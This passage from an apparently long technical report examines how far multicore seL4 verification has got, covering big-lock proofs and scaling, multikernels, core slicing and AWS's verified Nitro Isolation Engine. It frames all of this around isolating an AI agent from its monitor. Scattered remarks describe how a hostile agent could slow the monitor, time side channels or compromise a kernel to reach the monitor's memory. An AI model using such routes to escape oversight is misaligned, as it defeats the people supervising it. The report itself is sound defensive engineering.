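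In the page example, core 1 now reads 0, writes 1 and releases the lock before core 2 reads the count. Core 2 reads 1 and writes 2. Nothing can change the count between a core's read and its write, so the sequential proof of those three instructions still applies.

Lewis puts the existing seL4 proofs at more than a million lines, developed over 15 years, which is why reusing them matters. He describes a proof-of-concept framework designed to keep as many of them as possible. The sequential model gives the set of possible results and final states for each starting state. The concurrent model adds a trace of the steps in between, including steps by other cores. Verifiers can then consider interference only where it can happen and reuse sequential reasoning elsewhere.

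### What the lock leaves to prove

The lock itself must be proved correct. seL4 uses a CLH lock, in which each core has a small record in memory marked either Pending or Granted, and one spare record starts as Granted. To acquire the lock, a core marks its own record Pending. Then, in one indivisible operation, it adds that record to the end of a queue and retrieves the identity of the record that was previously last. It waits until that earlier record is marked Granted. To release the lock, the core marks its own record Granted, which lets the next core proceed, and takes over the earlier record for future use.

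Colvin and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL to prove that only the core at the head of the queue holds the lock and that no core can overtake another. They then examined which instructions an Arm processor may reorder. The lock breaks if reordering lets a core join the queue before it marks its record Pending. The record would still be marked Granted from its previous use, so the next core could enter the kernel while another was inside. An ordering constraint on the queue operation prevents this. The lock also needs a barrier at the end of the acquire operation and another at the start of the release operation, so that the kernel's memory accesses stay inside the locked section.

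Their theorem covers the algorithm with these constraints in place, but not the interrupt handling in seL4's version. It also doesn't show that the kernel uses the lock properly, which requires a separate proof that the kernel changes each shared variable only while holding the lock. Another proof is needed to show progress, meaning that every waiting core eventually acquires the lock. Colvin and colleagues lay the groundwork for that proof but don't complete it.

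Some kernel code has to run outside the lock, because a core must enter the kernel before it can request the lock. This invalidates an assumption in the single-core proof. On one core, only the current thread's control record and page table are in use, so the kernel can safely change or delete any others. On several cores, even a core that holds the lock can't assume this is safe, because other cores may be using those records and page tables.

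Suppose an operator stops an agent. Core 1 takes the lock and deletes the agent's process while core 3 is still running it. If the process then makes a system call, core 3 needs the process's page table and control record to reach the lock, but core 1 may already have deleted them.

Elphinstone and colleagues solve this by recording in each page table which cores have used it. Before the kernel deletes the table, it sends those cores an inter-processor interrupt, a signal from one core to another. The cores then switch to an idle loop with a permanent page table and discard their cached address translations. The kernel handles the deletion of a running thread's control record similarly. A proof must show that the kernel notifies every core that could still be using an object it is about to delete, and that each core stops using the object before the deletion.

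The signals can cause deadlock. Suppose core 1 holds the lock and signals core 3, which is waiting for the lock with interrupts disabled. If core 1 kept the lock until core 3 replied, and core 3 could not reply until it got the lock, both would wait forever. The verifiers have to rule out such deadlocks, and they can't use the single-core model to do so because it has no signals between cores.

The lock also doesn't restrict user programs, which can run and change their own memory without taking it. A kernel with a big lock therefore still needs a proof that it tolerates such changes.

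McLeod concludes that a big lock simplifies verification, "but not by a lot initially". The verifiers need a concurrent model of the kernel before they can reuse the old proofs inside the lock. Lewis adds that this approach provides no assurance until the whole proof is finished.

### How far one lock scales

Elphinstone and colleagues compared the big lock with two alternatives on an Intel server with two 14-core Xeon processors and a small ARM board with one four-core processor. One alternative used fine-grained locks, which protect individual data structures, so a typical message between two programs required four locks. The other, available only on the Intel machine, used hardware transactions, in which the processor runs the kernel code without taking the lock and undoes the work if another core has touched the same memory. After repeated failures, the kernel falls back on the big lock.

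In the first test, two threads on one core only sent each other messages. No other core competed for the kernel, so the test measured only the overhead of taking and releasing locks.

| Kernel version | Added cost on Intel | Added cost on ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Big lock | About 3% | 23% |
| Fine-grained locks | 20% | Over 70% |
| Hardware transactions | 17% | Not tested |

Barriers account for most of the overhead on ARM. In this test, the big-lock version executed 6 barriers and the fine-grained version executed 16, with each barrier taking 6 to 19 cycles.

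The second test ran an independent pair of threads on each core, with a random delay between messages. The pairs shared no kernel data except the lock. On the Intel server, the big lock scaled to all 14 cores of one processor when the delay averaged 4,000 cycles. Scaling across both processors required an average delay of 16,000 cycles. On the ARM board, the big lock scaled perfectly to four cores with a delay of only 500 cycles, and it outperformed the fine-grained locks. With no delay, it levelled off at three cores and the fine-grained locks overtook it.

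Much of the difference between the machines comes from how long it takes to move the lock between cores. A transfer between two cores' first-level caches took 17 cycles on the ARM board. On the Xeon machine, it took 115 cycles within one processor and 218 between the two processors.

For a more realistic workload, the team ran Redis, an in-memory database, to load the kernel as heavily as a real application could. Programs ran for an average of only 800 cycles between kernel entries on the core that handled the virtual network, and about 1,600 on the others. The big lock kept up with hardware transactions up to five cores, after which its throughput fell. Fine-grained locks reached only 60 to 75% of the throughput of transactions. These were single runs, so small differences mean little.

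A simple calculation predicts where a big lock stops scaling. Suppose each core would hold the lock for a fraction $f$ of its time if it never had to wait. Then $n$ cores together need the lock for a fraction $nf$. Only one core can hold it at once, so the lock saturates when $nf = 1$, or at about

$$n = \frac{1}{f}$$

cores. Any further cores mostly lengthen the queue.

This agrees well with the measurements. When at least four cores were active, the average time a core held the lock ranged from 323 to 613 cycles. With 323 cycles in the lock and 4,000 outside it, $f$ is about 7.5% and the limit is 13 cores. With 613 cycles in the lock and 16,000 outside, the limit is 27 cores, close to the server's 28. But on a single core the average was only 164 cycles, because the lock stayed in that core's cache. Estimating $f$ from a single-core test with the 4,000-cycle delay would therefore give a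 limit of 25 cores, almost twice the real one.

Performance starts to suffer before the lock saturates, because requests arrive at random and sometimes coincide. Elphinstone and colleagues model this with a standard result from queueing theory, originally about factory machines that share one repairman. If a core holds the lock for an average time $s$ and spends an average time $a$ outside it before the next request, the probability that the lock is free is

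$$P_0 = \left[\sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-i)!}\left(\frac{s}{a}\right)^i\right]^{-1}.$$

The lock is busy for a fraction $1-P_0$ of the time. A core that never waited would hold it for a fraction $f = s/(s+a)$ of the time, so the machine does as much work as $(1-P_0)/f$ such cores. For the eight-core server with an agent and a monitor, this number differs greatly between two illustrative values of $f$.

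| Illustrative $f$ | Demand for the lock from eight cores | Saturation limit | Work done, in cores that never wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 50 cores | 8.0 |
| 15% | 120% | 6.7 cores | 6.0 |

The lock wastes almost none of the machine's capacity when $f$ is 2%, but a quarter of it when $f$ is 15%. If the big lock is in a hypervisor, only time spent in the hypervisor counts towards $f$, because each guest kernel handles most of its own programs' system calls.

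A hostile agent could raise $f$ by calling the hypervisor in a loop. The queue limits the delay, since the monitor's core would wait for at most seven others. If each held the lock for 613 cycles, the wait would be about 4,300 cycles, or roughly 2 microseconds at the server's 2 GHz. Longer operations, such as destroying an object from which many others derive, could extend the wait.

### Short system calls, for and against

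Peters, Danis and colleagues (2015) argued in *For a Microkernel, a Big Lock Is Fine* that microkernels rarely need more than one lock. The system calls of a well-designed microkernel are so short that cores seldom compete for the lock under realistic loads. Elphinstone and colleagues, three of whom also wrote that four-author paper, contrast this with Linux, where system calls take much longer and a lock around the whole kernel would hold up other cores for long periods. Most seL4 calls take hundreds of cycles, not much longer than the sections of code that individual locks protect in other systems. Splitting seL4's lock would therefore add overhead to every call for little benefit.

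They also avoided fine-grained locks because their own attempt to add them to seL4 had produced subtle bugs and a kernel they considered too complex to verify at the time. Their argument for a single lock covers only cores that can exchange data quickly. For larger machines they recommended von Tessin's clustered multikernel, in which each group of neighbouring cores has its own kernel.

In the mailing-list exchange *CAmkES, Virtual Machines and Multicore Guarantees*, Klein and Obenour (2020) disagreed about how well the big lock would scale. Klein, who had led the original seL4 proof, again compared it to a fine-grained lock in Linux. Obenour, a developer, worried that it would not scale beyond a small number of cores. The calculation above supports both of them, since the limit depends on how often the workload enters the kernel.

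A newer objection is that the lock adds overhead even without contention. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney, where Elphinstone's team built the lock, reported in a poster at the seL4 Summit (2026) that it can add around 50% overhead to critical seL4 operations. Short system calls keep the queue short, but they also make the fixed time spent on locking a large share of each call. Zhu names neither the processor nor the operations in the abstract, so it is unclear why the figure is so much higher than the 3% and 23% measured in 2016. The higher figure still makes those results a weaker guide to current systems.

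The lock also makes timing on one core depend on activity on the others. A system call takes longer when another core holds the lock, or when the lock has to move from a distant cache. This makes it harder to guarantee that the monitor will respond within a fixed time. It also creates a side channel, because an agent can time its own system calls to estimate when the monitor is using the kernel. A functional correctness proof for several cores, like the single-core proofs, would not rule out such timing channels.

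### An unfinished proof

Nobody has completed a proof of big-lock seL4. A 2018 talk at PLDI, a programming languages conference, announced that work on multicore had begun and called it the most substantial change to the seL4 proofs up to then. Klein said in 2020 that the work was continuing but that the team had published almost nothing on it. In 2022, McLeod described verified configurations with a shared kernel as "still a long way away". *Multicore seL4 Verification*, an undated project page from Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group behind seL4, lists verification of the big-lock version as on hold for lack of funding.

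The CLH lock proof and Lewis's framework are progress, but they are only parts of a full proof. In Lewis's 2024 roadmap, work on a separate kernel for each core comes first, and the shared kernel comes later. In March 2026, Heiser confirmed in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* that the verification still applied only to a single core and that work on separate kernels was in progress. An operator who turns on the big lock today gets a multicore kernel without seL4's proofs.

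The September 2026 summit also included an alternative from Riverside Research that needs no lock. Its prototype runs the kernel on only one core, and the other cores forward their system calls to it, so kernel operations happen one at a time. The saturation limit would still apply, because one core does the kernel work for all of them. So far the prototype has only basic memory isolation, forwarded calls and remote scheduling, and its developers describe their ideas for a proof as preliminary.

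## What does giving each core its own kernel gain and cost?

A static multikernel runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, each with its own fixed share of memory. The kernels share no data, so they don't need a lock. In the seL4 version that Lewis describes, the kernels never interact. Programs on different cores communicate through shared memory and inter-processor interrupts. The system calls stay almost the same as on one core.

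In the page-count example, each kernel now counts only its own pages. Two cores can still interleave their six instructions in 20 orders, but all 20 give the right counts because neither core accesses the other's count.

### Two kernels in one memory

McLeod gives a sample configuration for two kernels. The addresses are hexadecimal.

| Address range | Size | For kernel 0 | For kernel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
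| 40000000 to 4FFFFFFF | 256 MiB | Own memory | Reserved |
| 50000000 to 5FFFFFFF | 256 MiB | Reserved | Own memory |
| 60000000 to 6FFFFFFF | 256 MiB | Shared pool | Shared pool |

Each kernel treats the shared pool as device memory. Programs can map it into their address spaces, but seL4 never puts its own data structures there. Page tables, thread records and capabilities therefore stay in a region that belongs to one kernel.

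In McLeod's example, a client on one core asks an "adder" program on the other to do a sum.

1. The client writes its numbers to a page in the shared pool.
2. It makes a system call that uses a capability for inter-processor interrupts, and kernel 0 interrupts the other core.
3. Kernel 1 receives the interrupt and passes it to the adder as a notification.
4. The adder acknowledges the interrupt, reads the numbers, writes the answer and signals back in the same way.

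On a single core, the client could call the adder through a message channel that the kernel provides, but across cores the programs have to implement that call themselves using memory and signals.

### What keeps the single-core proof valid

With a big lock, a core can rely on others leaving the kernel's data alone only while it holds the lock. In a static multikernel, it can rely on this all the time. Let $M_i$ be the private memory of kernel $i$, and let $x'$ be the value of a variable $x$ after one step by any other core. Core $i$ relies on

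$$x \in M_i \;\Rightarrow\; x' = x.$$

In return, core $i$ guarantees that it never changes anything in $M_j$ for any other kernel $j$. If every core keeps this guarantee, each kernel behaves as it would on a machine of its own, and its sequential proof still applies. The shared pool is an exception because a program on another core can change it at any moment, so the verifiers must show that no kernel depends on its contents.

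The guarantee also needs a proof. It must show that the private regions do not overlap when the machine boots, that each kernel keeps its data structures inside its own region, and that no kernel gives a program or a device access to another kernel's region. The processor does not enforce this, since every kernel runs in the most privileged mode and could write to any address.

Proofs about the individual kernels are not enough, because a small configuration error can make their memory regions overlap. Suppose someone enters the size of kernel 0's region as 10001000 instead of 10000000. The region now ends one 4 KiB page too late, so its last page is also the first page of kernel 1's region. Each kernel still meets its specification when considered alone, but the two can overwrite each other's data.

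### A lock within clusters, separation between them

In 2012, von Tessin's *The Clustered Multikernel* proved that kernels on different cores stay separate in a design that combines both approaches. A clustered multikernel divides the cores into groups called nodes. The cores in a node share one kernel under a big lock, while each node has its own kernel and memory. An operator can put cores that exchange data quickly into the same node, where the lock adds the least overhead.

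His kernel isolation theorem has two parts. After boot, the memory set aside for kernel data is divided between the nodes without overlap. From then on, no kernel creates data structures outside the memory set aside for them. The second part took only a few dozen lines to prove because it is a special case of a result from the original seL4 proof.

The boot phase was harder because it is the only time the nodes share data. The first core works out which memory each node will get, writes this plan to memory and starts the first core of every other node. Those cores read the plan and start the remaining cores in their own nodes.

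Von Tessin modelled processors, including x86, that hold each write in a buffer before it reaches memory. On such a processor, a newly started core could read an out-of-date plan. Nobody had seen this happen on x86, but neither Intel's nor AMD's manuals ruled it out. The boot code therefore needs a barrier before each instruction that starts another core. He proved that, with these barriers, each core's view of memory during boot is the same as if it were running alone.

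After boot, he could consider each node separately. To extend the single-core proof to several cores in a node, he split the kernel's state in two. One part is common to all the node's cores. The other is local to each core and includes a pointer to the thread it is running. A step of the new model works as follows:

1. Choose any core in the node.
2. Combine its local state with the common state, which gives a complete single-core state.
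3. Take one step of the original single-core model.
4. Split the result into common and local parts again.

His lifting theorem states that if the single-core code refines its specification, the multicore version built this way refines the multicore specification. The definitions and proof take 150 lines. The theorem also applies to other kernels that satisfy its conditions.

seL4 did not meet one of those conditions. The single-core proof depends on invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every step, and the theorem requires that no invariant relate the common state to the local state. A few of seL4's invariants do, because they require the current thread to be in a valid state, and the pointer to that thread is local while the thread's record is common.

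Von Tessin had to prove these invariants by hand, and while trying he ran into the problem described earlier, in which one core deletes a thread that another is still running. The fix took only 80 lines of C, but it added two thread states and eight points at which the kernel can pause an operation, and one new invariant took 1,000 lines to prove.

He put the whole proof at about 12,000 lines, including an estimate for the unfinished parts, compared with 200,000 for the original seL4 proof. The proof had important gaps. He proved his theorems about the abstract specification and relied on refinement to extend them to the C code, but the boot code and the repair to thread deletion had no refinement proof. His kernel ran on x86, while the completed single-core proof was for an ARM processor. He assumed the lock worked and had not measured performance. The thesis that followed, *The Clustered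 Multikernel* (von Tessin, 2013), claims a verified multiprocessor kernel only "under certain assumptions" and leaves moving resources between nodes to future work.

### Proofcraft's roadmap

The current project starts with a simpler design in which each kernel runs on one core, without a lock. Lewis's 2024 roadmap has seven stages, planned so that users gain some assurance before the last one is finished.

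| Stage | Work | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify the new code, mainly the system call for inter-processor interrupts, as single-core code | Each kernel is correct if nothing interferes with it |
| 2 | List the proof obligations between kernels, such as separation of resources | People know what must hold, but have not proved it |
| 3 | Prove these obligations one by one with sequential methods | Kernels keep their resources separate, provided that the list is complete |
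| 4 | Add parameters to the specifications, such as where each kernel's memory lies | The specifications can describe several kernels on one machine |
| 5 | Model the kernels running together, with each kernel operation as one indivisible step | The model confirms some obligations and may reveal missing ones |
| 6 | Complete the tools for concurrent proofs | No new guarantee, but the last stage needs the tools |
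| 7 | Prove functional correctness with full concurrency | Each kernel's C code meets its specification while the others run |

Stage 5 treats each system call as if it finished before any other began. This simplification is reasonable because two operations that touch different memory give the same result in either order. But real system calls overlap, so the verifiers still have to justify the simplification for the C code in stage 7.

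Lewis marked only stage 1 as complete in 2024. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the whole project to finish in the third quarter of 2028 and doesn't show which stages are done. Support for one kernel per core is also still being developed in Microkit, a framework for assembling seL4 systems. The Foundation's *Microkit roadmap* lists it as active work in a development branch.

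The proofs for a single kernel have advanced further. According to the seL4 Foundation, Proofcraft has completed the proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors, where functional correctness and integrity were already proved. Each core of a multikernel could therefore start from a kernel with all three proofs. However, Lewis's roadmap ends with functional correctness, so proving noninterference between an agent on one core and a monitor on another would be an additional step.

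The performance case for separate kernels has since become stronger. Zhu, whose poster at the 2026 seL4 Summit reported a high overhead for the big lock, also found that a multikernel scaled better than the locked kernel and kept system-call overhead as low as on a single core. The abstract gives no figures for the multikernel.

### Core slicing

Hardware can also keep the kernels apart by stopping them from reaching each other's memory. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for cloud servers. Each customer gets a slice made up of whole cores, fixed ranges of memory and some devices. The customer can run any operating system there with full privileges, without anyone having to verify it.

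The design adds two features to the processor. The first is a set of lockable filter registers on each core, which specify which memory the core may reach and which other cores it may interrupt. Once the registers are locked, no software, however privileged, can change them until the core resets. The second is the ability to reset a single core, which only a trusted program on a separate management core can trigger.

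1. An untrusted manager chooses the cores, memory and devices for a new slice.
2. A small trusted program, the slicevisor, refuses the request if any of them already belongs to another slice.
3. The slicevisor sets the IOMMU so that the slice's devices can reach only the slice's memory, and then resets the chosen cores.
4. Each core starts in a second trusted program, the sliceloader, which sets and locks the filter registers.
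5. The sliceloader clears the slice's memory, loads the customer's operating system and hands over the cores.

From then on, only the customer's software runs on those cores until the slice ends. The slicevisor checks at the start that the slices are disjoint, and the locked registers keep them disjoint. The two trusted programs total 4,826 lines of source code. Zhou and colleagues kept them small to make formal verification feasible, but have not done it themselves.

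The team built two prototypes, and neither is a complete secure system. The first uses a RISC-V board with four application cores and a smaller core for management. RISC-V processors already have memory protection registers with a lock bit, which served as the filters. The board could not reset one core at a time, so a secure configuration had to fix all its slices at boot. The team tested secure creation and removal of slices only in an emulator. The board also lacked an IOMMU. The team used the second prototype, an Intel workstation with no security boundary, only to measure speed.

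| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Programs in a slice on RISC-V | Same speed as on the bare machine |
| Most affected program when a neighbour floods the shared cache | Almost 50% slower |
| Same test with the cache divided between slices | Under 5% slower |
| Graph analysis on Intel, in an ordinary virtual machine | 10% slower than on the bare machine |
| Database on Intel, in an ordinary virtual machine | 12% lower throughput |
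| Extra circuitry on a small RISC-V core | 3% for 16 more filter registers, 1.7% for resets |

On Intel, slices ran at about the speed of the bare machine. These figures show the speed gained by removing the hypervisor, but not any slowdown from the filters, which that prototype lacked. Zhou and colleagues expect the slowdown to be negligible, since the processor can compare an address with a few ranges while it does other work.

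The main obstacle is that Intel, AMD and Arm would have to add these features to their processors. They would also have to move some firmware off the customers' cores, where it runs with higher privileges than the operating system. Slicing doesn't prevent every leak between cores, and the cloud provider can't move a customer's running system to another machine.

### Dividing up the example server

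Suppose the eight-core server has 64 GiB of memory, and the operator gives six cores to the agent and two to the monitor. With one kernel per core, the memory might be divided like this.

| Region | Size | Cores with access |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory for kernels 0 to 5 | 6 × 0.25 GiB | One core each |
| Agent's virtual machine | 46 GiB | 0 to 5 |
| Private memory for kernels 6 and 7 | 2 × 0.25 GiB | One core each |
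| Monitor's virtual machine | 15 GiB | 6 and 7 |
| Messages between agent and monitor | 1 GiB | All eight |

A boot program can sort these 11 regions by address and make 10 comparisons to check that each one ends before the next begins. A single kernel on the agent's side controls the accelerator, and an IOMMU restricts the accelerator's DMA to the agent's 46 GiB.

The agent's virtual machine runs across six kernels, each handling one virtual processor. All six map the same 46 GiB of memory, so none may keep its own data there. This arrangement takes extra engineering, and McLeod still listed a multicore virtual machine example as unfinished in 2022. A clustered multikernel would need only two kernels, one for the agent's six cores and one for the monitor's two, but each kernel would need a lock.

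The cost of the fixed division depends on how evenly the load matches it. Let $c_i$ be the number of cores in partition $i$, and $d_i$ the number it could keep busy. With fixed partitions, the number of busy cores is

$$\sum_i \min(d_i, c_i),$$

while a system that can give any core to any program keeps

$$\min\Big(\sum_i d_i,\ \sum_i c_i\Big)$$

cores busy, ignoring the overhead of sharing.

| Agent could use | Monitor could use | Busy with fixed partitions | Busy with free sharing | Cores lost |
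|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the second case the agent is overloaded while the monitor is almost idle. A build that needs 48 core-minutes takes 8 minutes on six cores, compared with a little over 6 if the agent could also use the monitor's idle time. In the last case nothing is lost, and the monitor is guaranteed its two cores. With free sharing, a busy agent could take some of that time unless the scheduler reserved it.

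Running out of memory is usually worse than running out of cores. If the agent needs 50 GiB, its Linux guest must move data to disk or stop a process, even if 12 of the monitor's 15 GiB are free.

Whether a big lock wastes less than separate kernels depends on the workload. In the earlier calculation, a big lock reduced the output of eight cores to that of six when each core needed the lock for 15% of its time. For that workload, separate kernels would do better as long as both partitions stayed busy. If the programs rarely enter the kernel and the load shifts between agent and monitor, the lock wastes less.

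### Objections to a fixed division

In core slicing, slices can start and stop while the server runs, so the layout need not stay fixed from boot. This matters for agent platforms, which create and destroy sandboxes constantly. Each slice does need its memory in a few unbroken ranges. Zhou and colleagues point out that large cloud providers already divide their servers in much the same way, since ordinary virtual machines on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds get whole cores and a fixed amount of memory.

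To test whether broken-up free memory would be a problem, the team replayed more than 750,000 start and stop events recorded on a Microsoft Azure cluster over two months in 2021. With one range per slice, fewer than 0.3% of the virtual machines failed to fit where they had originally run. With two ranges, only 6 failed, and with three, none did. This shows that broken-up free memory is a small problem for ordinary cloud customers. The test did not count memory that customers had reserved but were not using, which accounts for more of the waste on the example server.

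The reply is also weaker for short-lived sandboxes. Zhou and colleagues exclude services that run small pieces of code on demand, and say slicing may suit them poorly. An operator could run a hypervisor inside one slice and use it to start a microVM for each task. The slice would then protect the monitor from the agents, but only the hypervisor would protect the agents from each other.

A multikernel could also move memory between running kernels. Before the second kernel received the memory, the first would have to remove every capability to it and make sure that no core or device was still using it. The verifiers would have to prove this transfer correct, because a proof about fixed regions would not cover it. McLeod sees the static design as a first step, with a common scheduler and other kinds of sharing to follow once the tools for concurrent proofs exist.

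In a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), David Cock of Neutrality called the static multikernel "the agreed path to multicore seL4" but warned that some of its limitations may require changes to seL4 itself. Neutrality is building an seL4 hypervisor for servers with hundreds of cores.

Separate kernels also duplicate services. Each kernel needs its own start-up program and its own memory for page tables and threads. A file server or network driver runs under one kernel, so programs on other cores must reach it through shared memory and interrupts, or the operator must run a second copy. The extra kernels themselves use little memory because seL4 is so small. Some network cards and disk controllers can appear as several virtual devices, so each partition can have its own. The remaining difficulty is mostly in programming, because developers must manually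 divide software written for a shared kernel. McLeod expects this to matter less for systems whose components and connections are fixed in advance, such as a monitor that exchanges messages with one agent.

The kernels must trust one another, which is the most serious objection to using this design for a sandbox. On the example server, any of the agent's six kernels that went wrong could overwrite the monitor's memory. The trusted computing base therefore includes all eight kernels, and an agent needs to take over only one of them. One proof can still cover all eight, with different memory addresses, because they are copies of the same program. But the copies also share the proof's assumptions, so if its model of the processor is wrong, every copy may have the same weakness.

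The kernels also depend on memory being divided correctly between them. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality pointed out that the memory map from a server's firmware covers the whole machine and doesn't specify which kernel should get which part. He proposed a separate program that runs before the kernels and gives each one a list of its resources. This would clarify which code the proofs cover, but a mistake in that program could still create the overlapping page described above.

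Filter registers would reduce both kinds of trust. A corrupted kernel on one of the agent's cores could not reach the monitor's memory, because the core's filters would block the access. An operator could also run verified kernels inside hardware slices. An agent would then need to defeat both its kernel and the filters to reach the monitor's memory, unless the slicevisor had given it the wrong memory.

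## What do today's verified hypervisors prove?

A commercial hypervisor with a machine-checked proof of isolation already runs on processors with 192 cores, while the seL4 Foundation expects its multikernel proof in 2028. In June 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the Nitro Isolation Engine to all customers of its Graviton5 servers. InfoQ (2026) describes these servers as the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation in production.

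### A small engine under a large hypervisor

Since 2017, the Nitro Hypervisor has kept customers apart on EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. It also contains device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, this complexity made a proof much harder, and AWS had not designed the hypervisor for verification. AWS therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into a new component written in Rust, the Isolation Engine, which is a separation kernel in Rushby's sense. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, where to put them and when to run them, but it can no longer access customers' data directly.

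*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes an engine that sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the Stage Two translation tables. A processor that runs virtual machines translates each memory address twice. The guest kernel's page tables turn a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address, and the Stage Two tables turn that into a real one. For example, if the agent's machine and the monitor's machine each have a page 5, the Stage Two tables might send the agent's page 5 to real page 812 and the monitor's to real page 90. An agent that takes over its guest kernel can rewrite the guest's page tables, but it can't reach real page 90 unless an entry in its Stage Two table leads there.

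Giving a machine more memory now takes a request from one component to the other:

1. The Nitro Hypervisor chooses a real page and asks the engine to map it into the machine. Such a request is a hypercall, the equivalent of a system call for a hypervisor.
2. The engine checks the request. To preserve isolation, it must refuse a page that belongs to another machine.
3. The engine writes the entry in the Stage Two table.
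4. When the machine gives the page up, the engine erases the contents before anyone can use the page again.

The same arrangement covers processor registers and devices. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls the engine the only component that mediates access to customer data. A bug in the rest of the hypervisor should therefore not expose the monitor's memory to the agent. It could still stop the monitor from running, because the hypervisor decides when each machine runs.

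### From Rust to logic

The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust called μRust ("micro Rust"). μRust leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses at run time which function to call. They defined the meaning of μRust inside Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that the seL4 team also used. Each μRust function becomes a function in Isabelle's logic. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that users can extend Isabelle's parser, so the specifications can contain text that looks like Rust.

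Every function has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition holds when the function starts, the function must finish, and the postcondition must hold when it does. In one published example, a virtual processor asks to turn itself on. It must already be running to make the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and leave everything else unchanged.

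"Everything else" is awkward to write down for a program that manages a whole server's memory. Separation logic makes it manageable. The formula $P * R$ means that memory splits into two parts with nothing in common, one satisfying $P$ and the other satisfying $R$. If a piece of code $c$ turns $P$ into $Q$, the frame rule gives

$$\frac{\{P\}\;c\;\{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\;c\;\{Q * R\}}.$$

Let $P$ describe the agent's Stage Two table and $R$ the monitor's. If we prove that the mapping code works correctly on the agent's table alone, we have also proved that the code leaves the monitor's table unchanged, whatever that table contains.

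To prove a contract, the verifiers work backwards through the code to compute the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the code to succeed. For an addition of two 64-bit numbers, it is $x + y < 2^{64}$, since otherwise the sum would overflow. They then show that the contract's precondition implies the weakest precondition. AWS's open-source library AutoCorrode automates much of the routine work in Isabelle. According to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoCorrode*, a copy of the project's description, the library can model memory either as abstract values or as the actual bytes, which matters for code that handles page tables.

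### Correctness, confidentiality and integrity

Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the proof at a 2026 conference on interactive theorem proving, divide its results into three classes.

Each verified operation is **functionally correct**, meaning it does what its contract specifies. The contracts require every operation to finish safely, so the proof also rules out endless loops, crashes and memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer.

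**Confidentiality** is a form of noninterference that exempts information the specification allows a guest to reveal. For example, a guest that powers itself off inevitably reveals this to the hypervisor.

**Integrity** means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other machine unchanged.

The contracts are too detailed to use directly for the last two results, so the team wrote a simpler specification in which each hypercall is an indivisible step. They then proved that the contracts refine this specification. Murray and colleagues used the same strategy for seL4.

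### Operations still outside the proof

Mulligan's announcement in December 2025 claimed correctness "for all operations". Chong and colleagues later gave a narrower list.

| Part of the engine | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Core hypercalls that manage virtual machines | Verified |
| Turning guests and their processors on and off | Verified |
| Various utility hypercalls | Verified |
| Handling of aborts, which occur when a guest's memory access or instruction fetch fails, or when the hardware reports an error later | A subset verified |
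| Management of PCI devices, such as network cards and disk controllers | Still to come |
| Virtual interrupt controller, which delivers interrupts to guests | Still to come |

Saidi claims isolation only for sequences of events that the verification covers. An agent's guest will go beyond those in ordinary use, when it receives interrupts and uses a network card, and it then depends on code that AWS has tested but not yet proved correct. That code is part of the same privileged component as the verified code, so a serious enough bug in it could break the isolation that the theorems describe. Rust makes such a bug less likely because its compiler rejects many memory errors, but it doesn't stop a programmer from connecting a device to the wrong virtual machine.

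### What the Nitro proof assumes

Saidi lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the proof's assumptions. The proof covers the source code, so a compiler error could still produce a faulty engine. The seL4 project removed its assumption about the compiler by extending its proof to the binary. The Isabelle model of the Graviton5 architecture could also differ from the real processor, as seL4's model of Arm could. AWS generated runnable programs from its specifications to test conformance. Such tests can reveal mistakes in a specification but can't rule them out.

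The assumption about concurrency is more interesting because 192 cores may call the engine at the same time. The engine uses locks and rendezvous barriers, which make every core wait until all of them have reached the same point. (These are unrelated to memory barriers, which control instruction order.) Mulligan reports separate proofs that these mechanisms work, done in two other tools: Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and Verus, which checks Rust programs with an automatic solver.

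Treating each hypercall as a single step requires proof that the engine holds the right locks for long enough, as well as proof that the locks themselves are correct. The same proof about holding locks is still missing for seL4's big lock. The argument must also connect results from three tools, none of which can check the others' proofs. Amazon Science promises a later post on how the team reasons about concurrent code. Until AWS publishes that argument in enough detail for others to check, the multicore part of the claim has weaker public support than the rest.

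AWS handles side channels through the way it allocates cores across EC2. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a rule that customers' instances never share a processor thread or a level 1 or level 2 cache. The isolation theorems don't establish this rule. As stated, the rule also doesn't cover the larger caches or the connection to memory, which several cores normally share.

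For now, customers have to take most of this on trust. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists an independent review among AWS's evidence, but that review dates from 2023, three years before the engine's launch. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Rerunning the proof should be easy, since Isabelle checked an earlier version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reviewers would spend most of their time checking that the specification defines private state and permitted flows as a customer would expect.

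The engine's effect on speed is also hard to judge from outside. InfoQ reports that the database company ClickHouse gained 36% in performance over the previous generation of servers without changing its code. But the new servers also have a new processor, and the figure doesn't separate its effect from the engine's.

### Three ways to reason about other cores

Mulligan credits several research systems, including CertiKOS and SeKVM, as inspirations. These two and VeriSMo, a security module from Microsoft Research, run on several cores, but their developers dealt with interference in quite different ways.

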